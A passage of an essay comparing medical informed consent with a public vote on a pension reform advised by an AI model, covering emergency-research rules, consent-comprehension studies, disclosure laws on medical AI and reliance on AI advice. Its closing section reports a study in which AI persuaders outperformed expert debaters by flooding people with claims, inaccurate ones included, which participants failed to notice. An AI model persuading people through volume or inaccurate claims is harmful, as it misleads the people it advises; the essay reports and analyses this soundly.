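
Medicine sometimes has to deal with a whole population too. A person bleeding heavily after a car crash can't discuss a clinical trial, and her family may be hours away. Since 1996, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed some emergency research without individual consent under 21 CFR 50.24. The patients' lives must be in danger, available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and taking part must offer a prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must also have no reasonable way to identify participants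 in advance, and an ethics board must approve the trial.

The rule also requires community consultation and public disclosure. In community consultation, researchers or the board discuss the trial with representatives of the communities where it will take place and those its patients will come from. In public disclosure, they tell those communities about the plans, risks and expected benefits before the trial starts, and publish the results afterwards. The board should consider what it hears, but it doesn't need the community's approval. After enrolment, researchers must inform the patient or her family as soon as they feasibly can, and the patient or her family may end her participation.

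Northfield Laboratories used this rule to test PolyHeme, a blood substitute made from human haemoglobin. Between 2003 and 2006 the trial enrolled 714 patients at 29 American trauma centres. Ambulance crews gave them either PolyHeme or the usual salt solution. In hospital, the PolyHeme group could keep receiving it for up to 12 hours, while the others got donated blood if they needed it. Several ethicists objected to the hospital phase because donated blood was a satisfactory treatment and the rule seemed to forbid withholding it without consent.

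People who lived near a participating hospital could refuse by wearing a blue bracelet. This protected them only if they had heard of the trial and had the bracelet on when they were hurt. Someone driving through from another state had almost no chance to refuse.

Hospitals held meetings and publicised the study, but the public record lacked the results of an earlier PolyHeme study in surgical patients, which Northfield had not published. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on that study in February 2006. Ten of the 81 patients who received PolyHeme had heart attacks within a week, and two of them died. None of the 71 patients in the comparison group had a heart attack. The company disputed that PolyHeme was to blame, but the results were relevant to anyone deciding whether to wear a bracelet.

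In the emergency trial, 13.4% of the patients assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with 9.6% of the others. The difference could have been due to chance. The FDA declined to approve the product in 2009.

The FDA calls its rule for emergency research an exception from informed consent. Even after meetings, advertisements and an ethics review, it doesn't claim that the community has consented for the patients. A pensions ministry that took similar steps and then announced that the public had consented to its use of AI advice would be claiming more than the FDA does.

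### Communities that could vote

The British company Oxitec wanted to release genetically modified male mosquitoes in the Florida Keys to reduce the numbers of *Aedes aegypti*, a species that spreads dengue and Zika. Most of the males' offspring would die before adulthood. In August 2016 the FDA cleared the way for a trial in Key Haven, a neighbourhood near Key West, and that November the local mosquito-control district held two non-binding votes. About 65% of voters in Key Haven rejected the trial, while about 58% across the county supported it.

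According to the ballot question, the trial would use genetically modified mosquitoes to suppress an invasive species that carries disease. The question didn't mention possible harms or other methods of control, although voters could find the government's environmental assessment and plenty of local argument elsewhere. The question alone would have failed the disclosure test in *Canterbury*.

Because Key Haven had refused, the district's elected board voted later that month to hold a trial somewhere else. The Environmental Protection Agency then took over responsibility for approving it, and Oxitec developed a new strain in which only the female offspring die. The agency and the board approved a trial of that strain in 2020 without another referendum, and Oxitec began releasing mosquitoes on three other islands in 2021. Homeowners had agreed to host the boxes of eggs, but neighbours whose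 gardens the mosquitoes could also reach had no such choice.

The votes also show that the result depends on where officials draw the boundary. A majority in the neighbourhood voted "no" while a majority in the county voted "yes", and a theory of consent for individual patients gives no way to decide which should have prevailed. The board's compromise respected the neighbourhood's separate vote, but people on the islands the board chose later never got a separate vote.

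Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim to consent as a group. The 2007 United Nations declaration on their rights says that states must consult them in good faith, through their own representative institutions, to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands. Governments dispute whether this amounts to a veto, and Canada's Supreme Court has held that the Canadian government's duty to consult Indigenous groups does not give them one while their land claims remain unproven. In 2013 India's Supreme Court left part of the decision about a bauxite mine in the Niyamgiri hills to village assemblies, many of whose members belonged to the Dongria Kondh people. The villagers had known about the plans for years, and a district judge observed their meetings. All 12 assemblies rejected the mine, and the government refused permission in 2014. The case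 supports the idea that a group can consent or refuse, but these were small communities deciding about a place where they had lived and worshipped for generations. An electorate divided over pensions has much less in common, and its majority would be deciding for people who oppose it.

### What voters are owed without consent

If the critics are right, the ministry should stop saying that the public consented and say that a majority approved its reform in a lawful vote. This gives it a weaker answer to the roofer, because it can't tell him that he agreed. It has to show him that the vote was fair and that there was good reason to put this burden on him. It might also owe some help to people whose bodies won't last another 14 months in the job.

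Much of the purpose of informed consent would remain even if this view is right. O'Neill thinks informed consent matters because it gives people reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced them. The ministry can't promise "no" voters freedom from coercion, because it will enforce the new retirement age on them, but it can still avoid deceiving them.

O'Neill suggests giving patients a limited amount of accurate information, with easy ways to get more. The ministry could do the same, as long as its two-page summary was honest by itself. Most voters would read nothing else, so the ministry couldn't claim to have disclosed the 15% chance of failure if it appeared only in a technical report.

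The ministry would owe the truth about the model to every voter, including those who had already decided. A majority couldn't excuse it from telling the truth to the rest. If it lied, it would wrong the people it lied to even if the lie changed no votes.

Dropping the word "consent" also changes what counts as failure. Voters would no longer need substantial understanding. Under a duty of honesty, the ministry would fail only if it hid something, misled people or explained the plan carelessly.

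The duty would also be easier to evade, because a ministry could publish an accurate leaflet that it knew hardly anyone could understand. To prevent that, the law would have to require the kind of survey that could have caught Ben's mistake. This leaves open whether a court could enforce that requirement.

The ministry would also have to be honest well before the ballot. If Hansson is right about finished proposals, it should publish the goal it plans to give the model, and the alternatives it has left out, while people can still change them. The emergency-research rule requires researchers to publish their results, which suggests that the ministry would have a duty after the vote too. Each year it could compare the fund's performance with the model's forecast in a public report. If the fund had fallen far behind by 2031, voters could use the report to demand another vote while most of the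 roofer's younger colleagues were still years from retirement.

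## How much patients and voters understand after being informed

If the law required the ministry to survey voters before printing its leaflet, officials could use methods from medicine, where researchers have been testing people's understanding of consent forms since at least 1969. The results matter most to those who think consent requires substantial understanding, but an adviser who owes people only an honest explanation also needs to know which explanations people don't understand.

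### What trial participants understand

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies covering 135 groups of patients, volunteers and parents. Most of these people had agreed to join a trial or to let their child join one.

| What participants had to grasp | Share who understood |
|---|---|
| They could leave the trial at any time | 75.8% |
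| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The possible benefits | 74.0% |
| The purpose of the trial | 69.6% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| The researchers would keep their information private | 66.2% |
| They could get other treatment if they left | 64.1% |
| The trial was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
| What a placebo was | 53.3% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% |

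Randomisation means that chance decides which treatment each participant gets. A consent form can explain this in one sentence, yet only about half the participants understood it. About a quarter didn't know they had the right to leave the trial.

Results vary widely around these averages. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that had published their questionnaires. Only 10% of participants in Argentine rheumatology trials understood randomisation, compared with 96% in one group of Americans considering an HIV vaccine trial. In a malaria vaccine study in Mali, 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones knew that taking part was voluntary. Some of this variation comes from differences in the questions and some from differences among the participants, so no single percentage describes how much patients understand.

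In their review, Tam and colleagues found that people with less education were less likely to understand randomisation, placebos and their right to leave a trial, and that critically ill patients were less likely to be able to name a risk. They also found no improvement on any item over 30 years. They suggest that understanding may have reached its limit, that trials may have become harder to explain, or that researchers may not have tried hard enough. They add that their analysis may have been too weak to detect progress.

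The table also doesn't show how many people understood everything they needed to. The purpose, benefits, risks and alternatives are roughly what the pension voters would have to understand about their reform. If understanding each of these were independent of understanding the others, about 22% of people would understand all four (0.696 × 0.740 × 0.670 × 0.641). The actual share is probably higher, because someone who understands one item is more likely to understand the others, but it can't exceed 64.1%, the lowest of the four figures.

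Pietrzykowski and Smilowska suspect that patients in ordinary care understand no more than trial participants, because researchers probably explain trials more thoroughly than busy doctors explain routine treatment. *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials* offers limited evidence on this from one cancer centre, where 20% of patients in both trials and routine care could not correctly name their diagnosis.

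### Feeling informed and being informed

People's own reports of whether they understood are unreliable, though asking for them would be much easier than testing people. In the Argentine study, 51.4% of participants rated their knowledge of their trial as high. When the researchers tested them, only 14.3% scored high, and 27.6% scored low. Most participants said they had read the whole consent form.

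Tam and colleagues found that people did worse when they had to answer in their own words than when they chose from a list. For example, 67.0% understood the risks according to the studies' various measures, but only 54.9% could name a risk.

Guessing probably explains part of the gap. Suppose that 60 of every 100 voters know that the pension model gives the fund a 15% chance of failing. If a survey asks whether this is true or false and the other 40 guess, about 20 will be right by luck. The ministry could then report that 80% of voters understood the risk, when only 60% did.

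### The therapeutic misconception

Many people in clinical trials think the researchers are simply treating them. In 1982 Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues described psychiatric patients who did not distinguish research from treatment, and called this the therapeutic misconception. Researchers have studied it ever since without agreeing on a definition, as Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007) complain in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*.

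*Reducing therapeutic misconception* (Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three forms of this misconception. A trial participant may think the doctors will adjust the treatment to suit her, when the trial's rules fix her dose and her drug is assigned at random. She may not realise that the trial's main purpose is to gain knowledge that could help future patients. Or she may expect too much personal benefit because she misunderstands how trials work.

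The misconception might explain why people find randomisation so hard to understand. Patients expect a doctor to choose the best treatment for them, but they read on a form that treatment is assigned "by chance", with no explanation of why any doctor would work that way. Christopher and colleagues therefore tried explaining the reasons first. They asked 154 patients with conditions such as diabetes, cancer and depression to consider joining a trial invented for the study. All of them watched an ordinary consent presentation, but about half first watched a 12-minute slideshow explaining that the researchers didn't know which treatment was better and why they needed to assign patients by chance.

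On a scale from 10 to 50, where higher scores mean more misconception, patients who saw only the ordinary presentation averaged 30.9. Those who also saw the slideshow averaged 24.9 according to the paper's results section, or 26.4 according to its abstract. A six-point difference is roughly equivalent to correcting two or three wrong answers out of ten. Similar shares of each group were willing to join (56.3% without the slideshow and 52.4% with it), but the study was too small to rule out a modest drop in willingness.

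A person can also understand what a trial is for and still get the odds wrong. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* discusses a proposal by Sam Horng and Christine Grady to call this "therapeutic misestimation". They think the therapeutic misconception is always an ethical problem, while the seriousness of a misestimate depends on its size and on the patient. For example, badly underestimating the chance that a drug will damage the nerves in the fingertips is a much more serious mistake for a professional violinist than for most people.

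Voters could make both kinds of mistake about the pension plan. A voter might misestimate the chance of failure, thinking it is 5% instead of 15%. She might also misunderstand what the model does, believing it worked out what would be best for people in her situation when the ministry had told it to keep the fund solvent. Correcting the number wouldn't fix that misunderstanding, so the leaflet would have to explain the purpose of the analysis before giving its result, much as the slideshow did for trials.

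### Rewriting the form

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviews randomised trials of 54 attempts to improve consent and combines the results of the 22 where this was possible. The table gives the average gain in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, a gain of 0.5 standard deviations would be 7.5 points.

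| Method | Average gain in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | Share of all attempts with a significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten consent form | 1.73 (0.99 to 2.47) | 41% |
| Longer discussion | 0.53 (0.21 to 0.84) | 50% |
| Video or other multimedia | 0.30 (−0.23 to 0.84) | 31% |

On average, rewriting the form looks by far the most effective, but that average is probably too high to rely on. Most attempts to rewrite forms found no significant improvement. In one, scores rose only from 56% to 58%, even though the researchers had shortened the form, added pictures and taken patients' suggestions. In another, a simplified booklet raised scores from 64% to 85%. The results vary so much that a ministry couldn't use their average to predict how much its own leaflet would improve understanding.

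Many of these trials were also small or used imaginary studies. Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, ran a much larger test inside a real trial of when people with HIV should start treatment. They randomly assigned 154 clinics to use either the standard form of 5,927 words or a concise one of 1,821. Afterwards, 4,229 participants answered questions about the trial. Randomisation was understood by 80.2% of those given the concise form and 82% of those given the standard one. The two groups also had similar overall scores and were about equally satisfied.

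Cutting more than two-thirds of the words neither harmed nor improved understanding. The form may have mattered less because nearly half the clinics usually spent an hour or more explaining the trial. The concise form was also only about one school grade easier to read. Voters would have no nurse to explain the text to them, so the quality of the writing could matter more in a ballot.

*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) tested consent forms without any conversation. The researchers asked 334 American adults to imagine they were considering joining a trial of a drug to prevent strokes. Each person read one of three forms online and answered 14 questions without being able to look back at it. The long form came from a real trial. For the medium-length form, the researchers rewrote the long one in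 simpler words and shorter sentences, and put the risks in tables. They based the short form on a two-page summary proposed by the FDA and wrote it in equally simple language.

| Form | Words | Average score | Felt well informed | Thought it was too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, 21 pages | 7,080 | 65.7% | 93.2% | 39.8% |
| Medium, 14 pages | 3,941 | 79.3% | 96.2% | 12.1% |
| Short, 3 pages | 1,376 | 69.3% | 95.9% | 16.1% |

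The medium form did clearly better than the other two, and the small difference between the long and short forms could have been due to chance. The medium and short forms were about equally easy to read, so simple language alone can't explain the medium form's advantage. The medium form may have had room to explain things that the short form only mentioned. People who read the short form were more likely to say they wanted more information about the study's procedures.

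The last two columns would be a poor guide for a ministry. More than 93% of readers of each form felt well informed, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed a problem with the long one. Fewer people complained about length with the medium form than with the short one, though that difference could have been due to chance.

The experiment is an imperfect guide to real decisions because nobody's health depended on the answer and timers on each page encouraged people to keep reading. Citizens who receive a 14-page leaflet at home have no timer, and many would probably stop after the first page.

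### Asking people to explain it back

The most promising method is to find out what the person has misunderstood and explain it again. In "teach-back", a doctor asks the patient to repeat the information in her own words and corrects any mistakes. Glaser, Nouri and Fernandez (2020), in *Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent*, reviewed 60 attempts to improve consent to medical and surgical procedures. Comprehension improved significantly in 43% of the attempts that used written material, 56% of those that used audiovisual material and 85% of those that used interactive digital tools. It also improved in all three attempts that combined conversation with teach-back or a test and feedback, though three is a small number to judge from.

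In an older trial that Nishimura and colleagues include, elderly volunteers who got a question wrong took the quiz again, up to three times. They averaged 89%, while a comparison group averaged 69%. Some of them may have learned only the answers to that quiz, which is why teach-back has people use their own words.

Doctors don't use the teach-back method much. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* mentions a 2021 survey in which only 17.0% of trainee doctors in internal medicine routinely asked patients to explain their plans for after leaving hospital. The method takes time, and doctors may have to repeat their explanation if the patient hasn't understood it.

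Simpler changes to the presentation can help particular groups. *Medical graphics to improve patient understanding and anxiety* describes a trial with 301 elderly patients who were about to have a heart valve replaced. Those who got a consent form in comic style answered 12.8 of 14 questions correctly on average, compared with 11.3 in the control group. The gain was 1.8 questions among patients with impaired thinking and memory and 1.0 among the rest. A comic about pension finance would most help the people who get the least from an ordinary leaflet, though a ministry might find the format undignified.

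### Explanations by AI

Language models could provide such conversations at little cost. A patient could ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly without embarrassment, at any hour and in her own language. This could help patients who are afraid to ask questions, as 10% of participants in one Canadian study admitted they had been.

Some early trials found that patients engaged well with chatbots and were satisfied with them, and in one study an AI-supported process completed consent 11 days sooner than a process run only by people. But satisfaction is a weak measure of understanding, and speed doesn't measure it. Language models also sometimes produce confident but false statements, and this may be impossible to eliminate. Patients who need the explanation are unlikely to notice such errors. Doctors can check the chatbot's explanations, but this takes up some of the time the chatbot was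 meant to save.

*Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025) tested what the British public thinks of using AI to obtain patients' consent to surgery. The researchers showed 376 adults a conversation in which a patient called Robin learns about gallbladder surgery and then signs a consent form. GPT-4 had written the conversation, which was the same for everyone. Some participants read that Robin was talking to the surgeon, others to a junior doctor, and the rest to an AI app called Consent-GPT.

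About 98% of participants agreed at least somewhat that Robin's consent was valid when they thought the surgeon had explained the operation, compared with 96% for the junior doctor and 88% for the app. Participants were much less happy with the app as an experience. More than a third said they would not be satisfied with the process if they were Robin, even though the app gave Robin two weeks to ask questions and the doctors gave only ten minutes on the morning of the operation.

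The researchers then asked whether Robin could justifiably sue the hospital after a complication. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median answer was 20 if the app had mentioned the complication beforehand and 81 if it hadn't. When a surgeon informed Robin instead, the medians were 10 and 75. Whether the risk was mentioned therefore mattered far more than whether a human or a machine explained the procedure.

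The study measured what people think of someone else's consent, so it can't show whether Robin, or a real patient, would understand more after talking to an AI. It suggests that a pensions ministry could use a chatbot to answer voters' questions without most people dismissing the exercise. But the ministry would need to check the chatbot for omissions as well as false statements, and omissions are harder to find because every statement in a transcript can be true while something important is missing. For example, a voter might ask what happens to her pension and get a correct answer about the retirement age that doesn't mention the 15% chance of failure.

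### What voters learn

Research on voters covers both whether a few citizens learn when they study a subject together and whether everyone else learns from what those citizens write.

Members of mini-publics, which are randomly chosen groups like Fishkin's panels, usually learn. Their days of questions and debate resemble the long discussions that help patients. Without a comparison group, though, researchers can't easily tell from surveys before and after the meetings whether people learned from the meetings, from the news, or from having already seen the questions.

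Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review tries to pass this learning on to the electorate. In 2010 a panel of 24 randomly selected voters spent five days examining Measure 73, a proposal to lengthen prison terms for certain repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers. They questioned campaigners and experts, then wrote a statement with their main findings and the arguments on each side. The panel voted 21 to 3 against the measure. The state printed the statement in the official pamphlet it sends to voters.

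Panel members overwhelmingly said they had learned enough to make an informed decision. After five days they probably had, but the example of the Argentine patients shows that such answers are weak evidence of understanding.

In two studies published in 2018, the political scientist John Gastil and his colleagues looked at people who had only read the statement. In an online experiment, voters who read it knew more about the measure than voters who didn't, and reading it also affected how they weighed competing values and how they planned to vote. In a telephone survey, people who had used the statement in the real election voted differently from people who hadn't, but some of the survey's other results were mixed.

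The experiment is better evidence that reading the statement causes learning, because people were randomly assigned to read it. In a real election, people who read the pamphlet may already know more about politics than those who throw it away. The survey better shows what happens when nobody asks people to read it. Measure 73 passed despite the panel's opposition, so the statement didn't decide the result.

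Gastil and Kristinn Már later analysed further reviews and found that the statements improved knowledge even among readers whose political loyalties gave them reason to resist the facts. This is encouraging for a pension vote, where supporters and opponents of the government would probably start with different beliefs about the fund.

But a statement can't inform people who never see it. In 2012 and 2014, only about half of Oregon's voters had heard of the review. If half the electorate read a pension statement, and the share of readers who understood the 15% risk rose from 40% to 60%, understanding across the whole electorate would rise only from 40% to 50%. Doubling the number of readers would help the ministry as much as doubling the effect on each reader.

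### Facts that people learn and facts they don't

Comparing patients' and voters' scores directly is risky because researchers asked them different questions. Both kinds of research suggest that people can learn a specific fact from a short, clear text, such as that they may leave a trial or that a measure would lengthen certain criminal sentences. More information seems to help with such facts. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* reports an earlier review in which people who got more information were more aware that they were joining a research study, could refuse or leave, and had other treatments available, but were not more aware of randomisation.

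Facts that contradict what people expect of an adviser seem harder to teach. In one study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, 90% of 50 American cancer patients knew that they could leave the trial, but only 20% understood that its benefits were uncertain and that it carried extra risks. The patients may have readily believed that they could leave, but found it much harder to believe that their doctors didn't know whether the treatment would work.

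Randomisation can be taught, since about four in five participants in the HIV trial answered the question about it correctly. However, they only had to pick "a random method like flipping a coin" from a list. It would be useful to know how many could have explained why the researchers would use such a method.

By analogy, voters should easily learn that a "yes" means retiring 14 months later. The 85% figure will be harder to grasp, because voters must accept that an official analysis is uncertain and that the people presenting it can't fully explain where the number comes from. We can't judge from research on the Oregon statements how well voters would learn this, because those statements dealt mainly with what a proposed law would do.

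### A better pension leaflet

The planned two-page summary is about as long as the short form in the stroke experiment, which people understood no better than the 21-page one. The ministry should probably test the two-page version against something longer, perhaps eight pages with tables and very plain language. It should also be wary of attaching a long report to a short summary, because Emanuel and colleagues note that participants routinely ignore the full consent form when it comes with a short summary.

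The leaflet could introduce the forecast like this:

> Nobody knows whether the pension fund will last until 2060. A computer model simulated many possible futures, with different numbers of births and different wages. If the retirement age rises by 14 months, the fund lasts in about 85 of every 100 of those futures. In the other 15 it runs out of money. The real chance could be better or worse, because the model may be wrong.

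This version begins with the uncertainty, as the slideshow about trials did, and gives the chances of both failure and success. To test whether voters would understand it better than "an 85% chance of solvency", the ministry could send each version to a random sample of a few hundred people and ask them to explain in their own words what might happen to the fund.

Teach-back is impractical for millions of people, but a short online quiz could imitate part of it. A voter who chose the wrong answer would see an explanation and could try again. The quiz would have to be voluntary and anonymous, so that it couldn't become a test of who deserves to vote. Officials could use the wrong answers to find confusing passages while there was still time to correct them. The quiz would miss people who don't go online, and those who took it would probably be more interested in pensions than most, so the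 ministry would still need its random samples.

### What the tests don't measure

Many studies of understanding also measure memory. Some of the studies that Tam and colleagues included tested people more than a year after they had agreed to join a trial, and fewer people could name a risk when they were tested later. Someone who has forgotten a side effect by then may have considered it carefully when they agreed.

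Voters can keep the leaflet beside them while they fill in a postal ballot, so an open-book test might be fairer. But when patients in an Italian study could search the consent form for the answers, the share who understood the benefits still ranged from about 35% to 97%, depending on whether they found the right passage.

The tests are also weak evidence of whether people used what they understood. A patient may correctly tick "nerve damage" on a list of side effects without imagining it in her own hands. The roofer could likewise pass a quiz about the 14 months without considering whether his back would last that long.

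Researchers usually test one fact at a time and rarely try to judge the decision as a whole. According to Global Family Doctor's *421 Interventions effective for promoting informed consent*, a 2013 review of consent to surgery and other invasive procedures found 65 studies with more than 9,000 participants. Only one tried to measure informed consent as a whole, and its methods left it at high risk of bias. A ministry that reported "70% understanding" would have to say which facts it had asked about, and someone would have to decide which of those facts a voter could get wrong and still give informed consent.

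Most medical studies include only people who said "yes". Tam and colleagues found too few studies of people who had declined a trial to analyse them separately. A doctor may not worry much about this gap, since a patient who refuses an operation won't have one. In a pension vote, however, a misinformed "no" counts as much as a misinformed "yes". The ministry would therefore have to test both groups and correct mistakes that help its own side as promptly as those that hurt it.

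## Whether people can judge when an AI adviser deserves reliance

A voter may understand an AI model's estimate that a pension fund has an 85% chance of survival and still not know whether to believe it. Some patients are now in a similar position because their doctors' advice depends on AI output that neither the patients nor the doctors can check.

### Advice the doctor can't check

In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2020) imagines a man with prostate cancer who can have surgery or let his doctors monitor the tumour. His doctor recommends surgery and explains that it could leave him impotent or incontinent. She doesn't mention that an AI system recommended surgery after analysing his age, the size of his tumour and other details in his health record.

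Cohen thinks American law probably allows a doctor not to tell patients that she used AI. Doctors draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients, and nobody expects them to list these sources. If the AI's output is just another input, they don't have to mention it either.

Other comparisons are less favourable to the doctor. If she had consulted a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, any reasonable patient would want to know. She can't explain an opaque AI system's answers, but a doctor can have good reason to rely on something she can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, but they had good reason to believe that it did work, which nobody has for the toy. A doctor doesn't even need to have read the evidence for a drug, because FDA approval gives her a reason to trust it.

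This suggests a rule that doctors must disclose their reliance on an AI system only if it lacks approval or a similar sign of reliability. Cohen is unsure that reasonable patients would limit disclosure to those systems. He also asks why lawmakers who want these systems reviewed wouldn't simply require a review.

Courts have sided with patients who agreed to an operation by one surgeon but were operated on by another. Cohen extends this to a patient who goes to a famous diagnostician and unknowingly receives a diagnosis made by a junior colleague. An AI system is most like the junior colleague when the doctor adopts its answer automatically. Cohen thinks patients would also have a stronger claim if the system was opaque, if the hospital used it to cut costs, or if they asked about AI and the doctor lied. According to Verdict's *Is Informed Consent Necessary When Artificial Intelligence Is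 Used for Patient Care* (2024), no court had yet tested how much patients must be told about AI.

The pension vote has several of the features that worry Cohen. The model is opaque, the ballot contains only its recommendation, and the model's goal was to protect the fund's finances. Even someone who thinks most doctors need not tell patients when they use AI could therefore expect the ministry to disclose its use of the model.

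### Accuracy without an explanation

Cohen cites the philosopher Alex John London for the aspirin example. The example supports a broader argument that doctors may use a system nobody can explain if tests have shown it is accurate.

Medicine already largely works this way. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and it is still unclear why it works. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove much more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. If hospitals chose a less accurate system to get explanations, some patients would suffer from avoidable mistakes.

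A system can predict accurately and still give dangerous advice. Rich Caruana and his colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated those with asthma as less likely to die than the others. This was true in the hospital records, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the predictions to decide whom to send home, they would have withdrawn the care that was keeping asthmatic patients alive.

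Defenders of tested accuracy can reply that researchers should test a system the way doctors will use it. They could run a trial in which some doctors act on its advice and others don't, then compare what happens to their patients. This seems right, but it means a high score on old records isn't enough.

Some researchers explain an opaque model's answers afterwards, using a second, simpler model that roughly reproduces them. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a critique by Boris Babic, Cohen and others, who point out that the opaque model still makes the decision. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand how a system behaves and can make doctors and AI more accurate together. For the pension model, such an explanation might be that birth rates and wages account for most of the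 forecast. This could help an economist look for mistakes, but a voter couldn't use it to judge whether the 85% was right.

In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (2025), the lawyer Kayte Spector-Bagdady and London argue that a hospital can't make up for a lack of evidence by asking patients to accept an untested AI tool, because patients can't assess its defects.

Patients can choose whether to use some medical AI tools, while others are part of how a hospital runs. A patient can decide whether to talk to a mental-health chatbot before her first therapy appointment. She usually can't opt out of a system that scans every patient's record for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Both tools need evidence that they are safe and effective, but on one view consent is appropriate only for the chatbot. An AI model that advises a ministry on pensions is more like the sepsis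 system, since its advice would apply to everyone. On that view, the ministry should have the model properly tested before holding a vote, and a "yes" majority wouldn't excuse a failure to test it.

### What the new laws require

American states have begun to require disclosure without waiting for the courts. In May 2026, Holland & Knight (2026) noted that Congress had yet to pass significant legislation on AI in healthcare. The states have been busier. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* counted 33 new laws in 22 states within a single year, out of more than 280 bills. California and Texas have some of the clearest duties to patients:

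| Law | In force since | What patients must be told |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | January 2025 | That generative AI wrote a message about their health, and how to reach a human |
| Texas SB 1188 | September 2025 | That a practitioner is using AI for diagnosis |
| Texas HB 149 | January 2026 | That AI is part of their care, normally by the day of treatment |

California's requirement has a large exception. According to AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)*, a provider can leave out the disclaimer if a licensed professional has reviewed the message. The exception makes sense if the professional can spot mistakes, but it would be less reassuring for a recommendation like the one in Cohen's example, which the doctor could read but not check.

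These laws ensure that patients know AI was involved, but not how often it is wrong. A patient who is told that "AI assisted in your diagnosis" has a reason to ask questions but may not know which ones.

HB 149 also places a duty on government agencies that offer the public an AI system intended to interact with consumers, according to an analysis by the Texas Legislature. If the pensions ministry were in Texas, this duty would presumably cover a chatbot that answered voters' questions. It probably wouldn't cover the model behind the reform, because voters never interact with it.

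There is less evidence about what patients want to know. Cohen wrote in 2020 that he knew of no published study on whether learning about an AI system's role would change patients' decisions. The closest was a survey of more than 11,000 people in several countries on whether they would let a robot operate on them if studies showed it did better than a doctor. In Britain, 36% would accept minor surgery and 27% major surgery, compared with 73% and 69% in Nigeria. The survey measured willingness to have robotic surgery, not whether people want to know about software that advises a doctor.

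Cohen also thinks the answers to such surveys could change within a few years. Whether people care about AI in their treatment depends partly on how common they think it is, and that depends on whether doctors have to mention it. Special warnings might put patients off good advice by making it seem unusually risky. A ministry would face the same problem if it warned people about its AI model but not about the errors in its older forecasts.

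### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

To rely on an adviser well, people have to follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Trusting all of its advice more, or all of it less, doesn't achieve this.

Suppose an AI system chooses correctly between two treatments 80% of the time. A patient who always follows it will be right equally often. Another patient, who can't tell its good advice from its bad advice, follows it in a random 80% of cases and chooses the other treatment in the rest. She will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so she would be better off always following it. To do better than 80%, she would have to reject more bad recommendations than good ones. For example, if she rejected 12 of every 20 bad recommendations and 8 of every 80 good ones, she would be right 84% of the time.

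A 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* suggests that even clinicians have trouble judging when to rely on an AI adviser. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose invented patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced it. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. With highlighting, the drop was 9.1 points, an improvement that could have been due to chance.

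The clinicians followed bad advice often enough to do worse than they would have done alone, and the explanations didn't reliably warn them. The experiment used one kind of explanation and invented cases, so a better explanation might help more. But the clinicians were trained and could see the X-rays for themselves, while a voter has much less information for judging a forecast for 2060.

A layperson may find it more useful to ask how often an adviser is right than whether a particular piece of advice is right. A patient, for example, can find this out without understanding any medicine, provided somebody has kept a record of how often the adviser was right.

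### When an AI argues for its own advice

An AI system that can hold a conversation can also defend its recommendation, and voters could question it until they were satisfied. This may not solve the problem of opacity, since the system might satisfy them by being persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. Debaters in the study had chosen most of the policies because they expected to argue for them well. The table shows how much further each persuader moved people's ratings than a non-political chat did.

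| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two studies) | 13.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and had researched the issues in advance. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI lost its advantage over them only when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages.

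The AI seems to have persuaded people mainly by providing a lot of information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when the researchers restricted it. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one). Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

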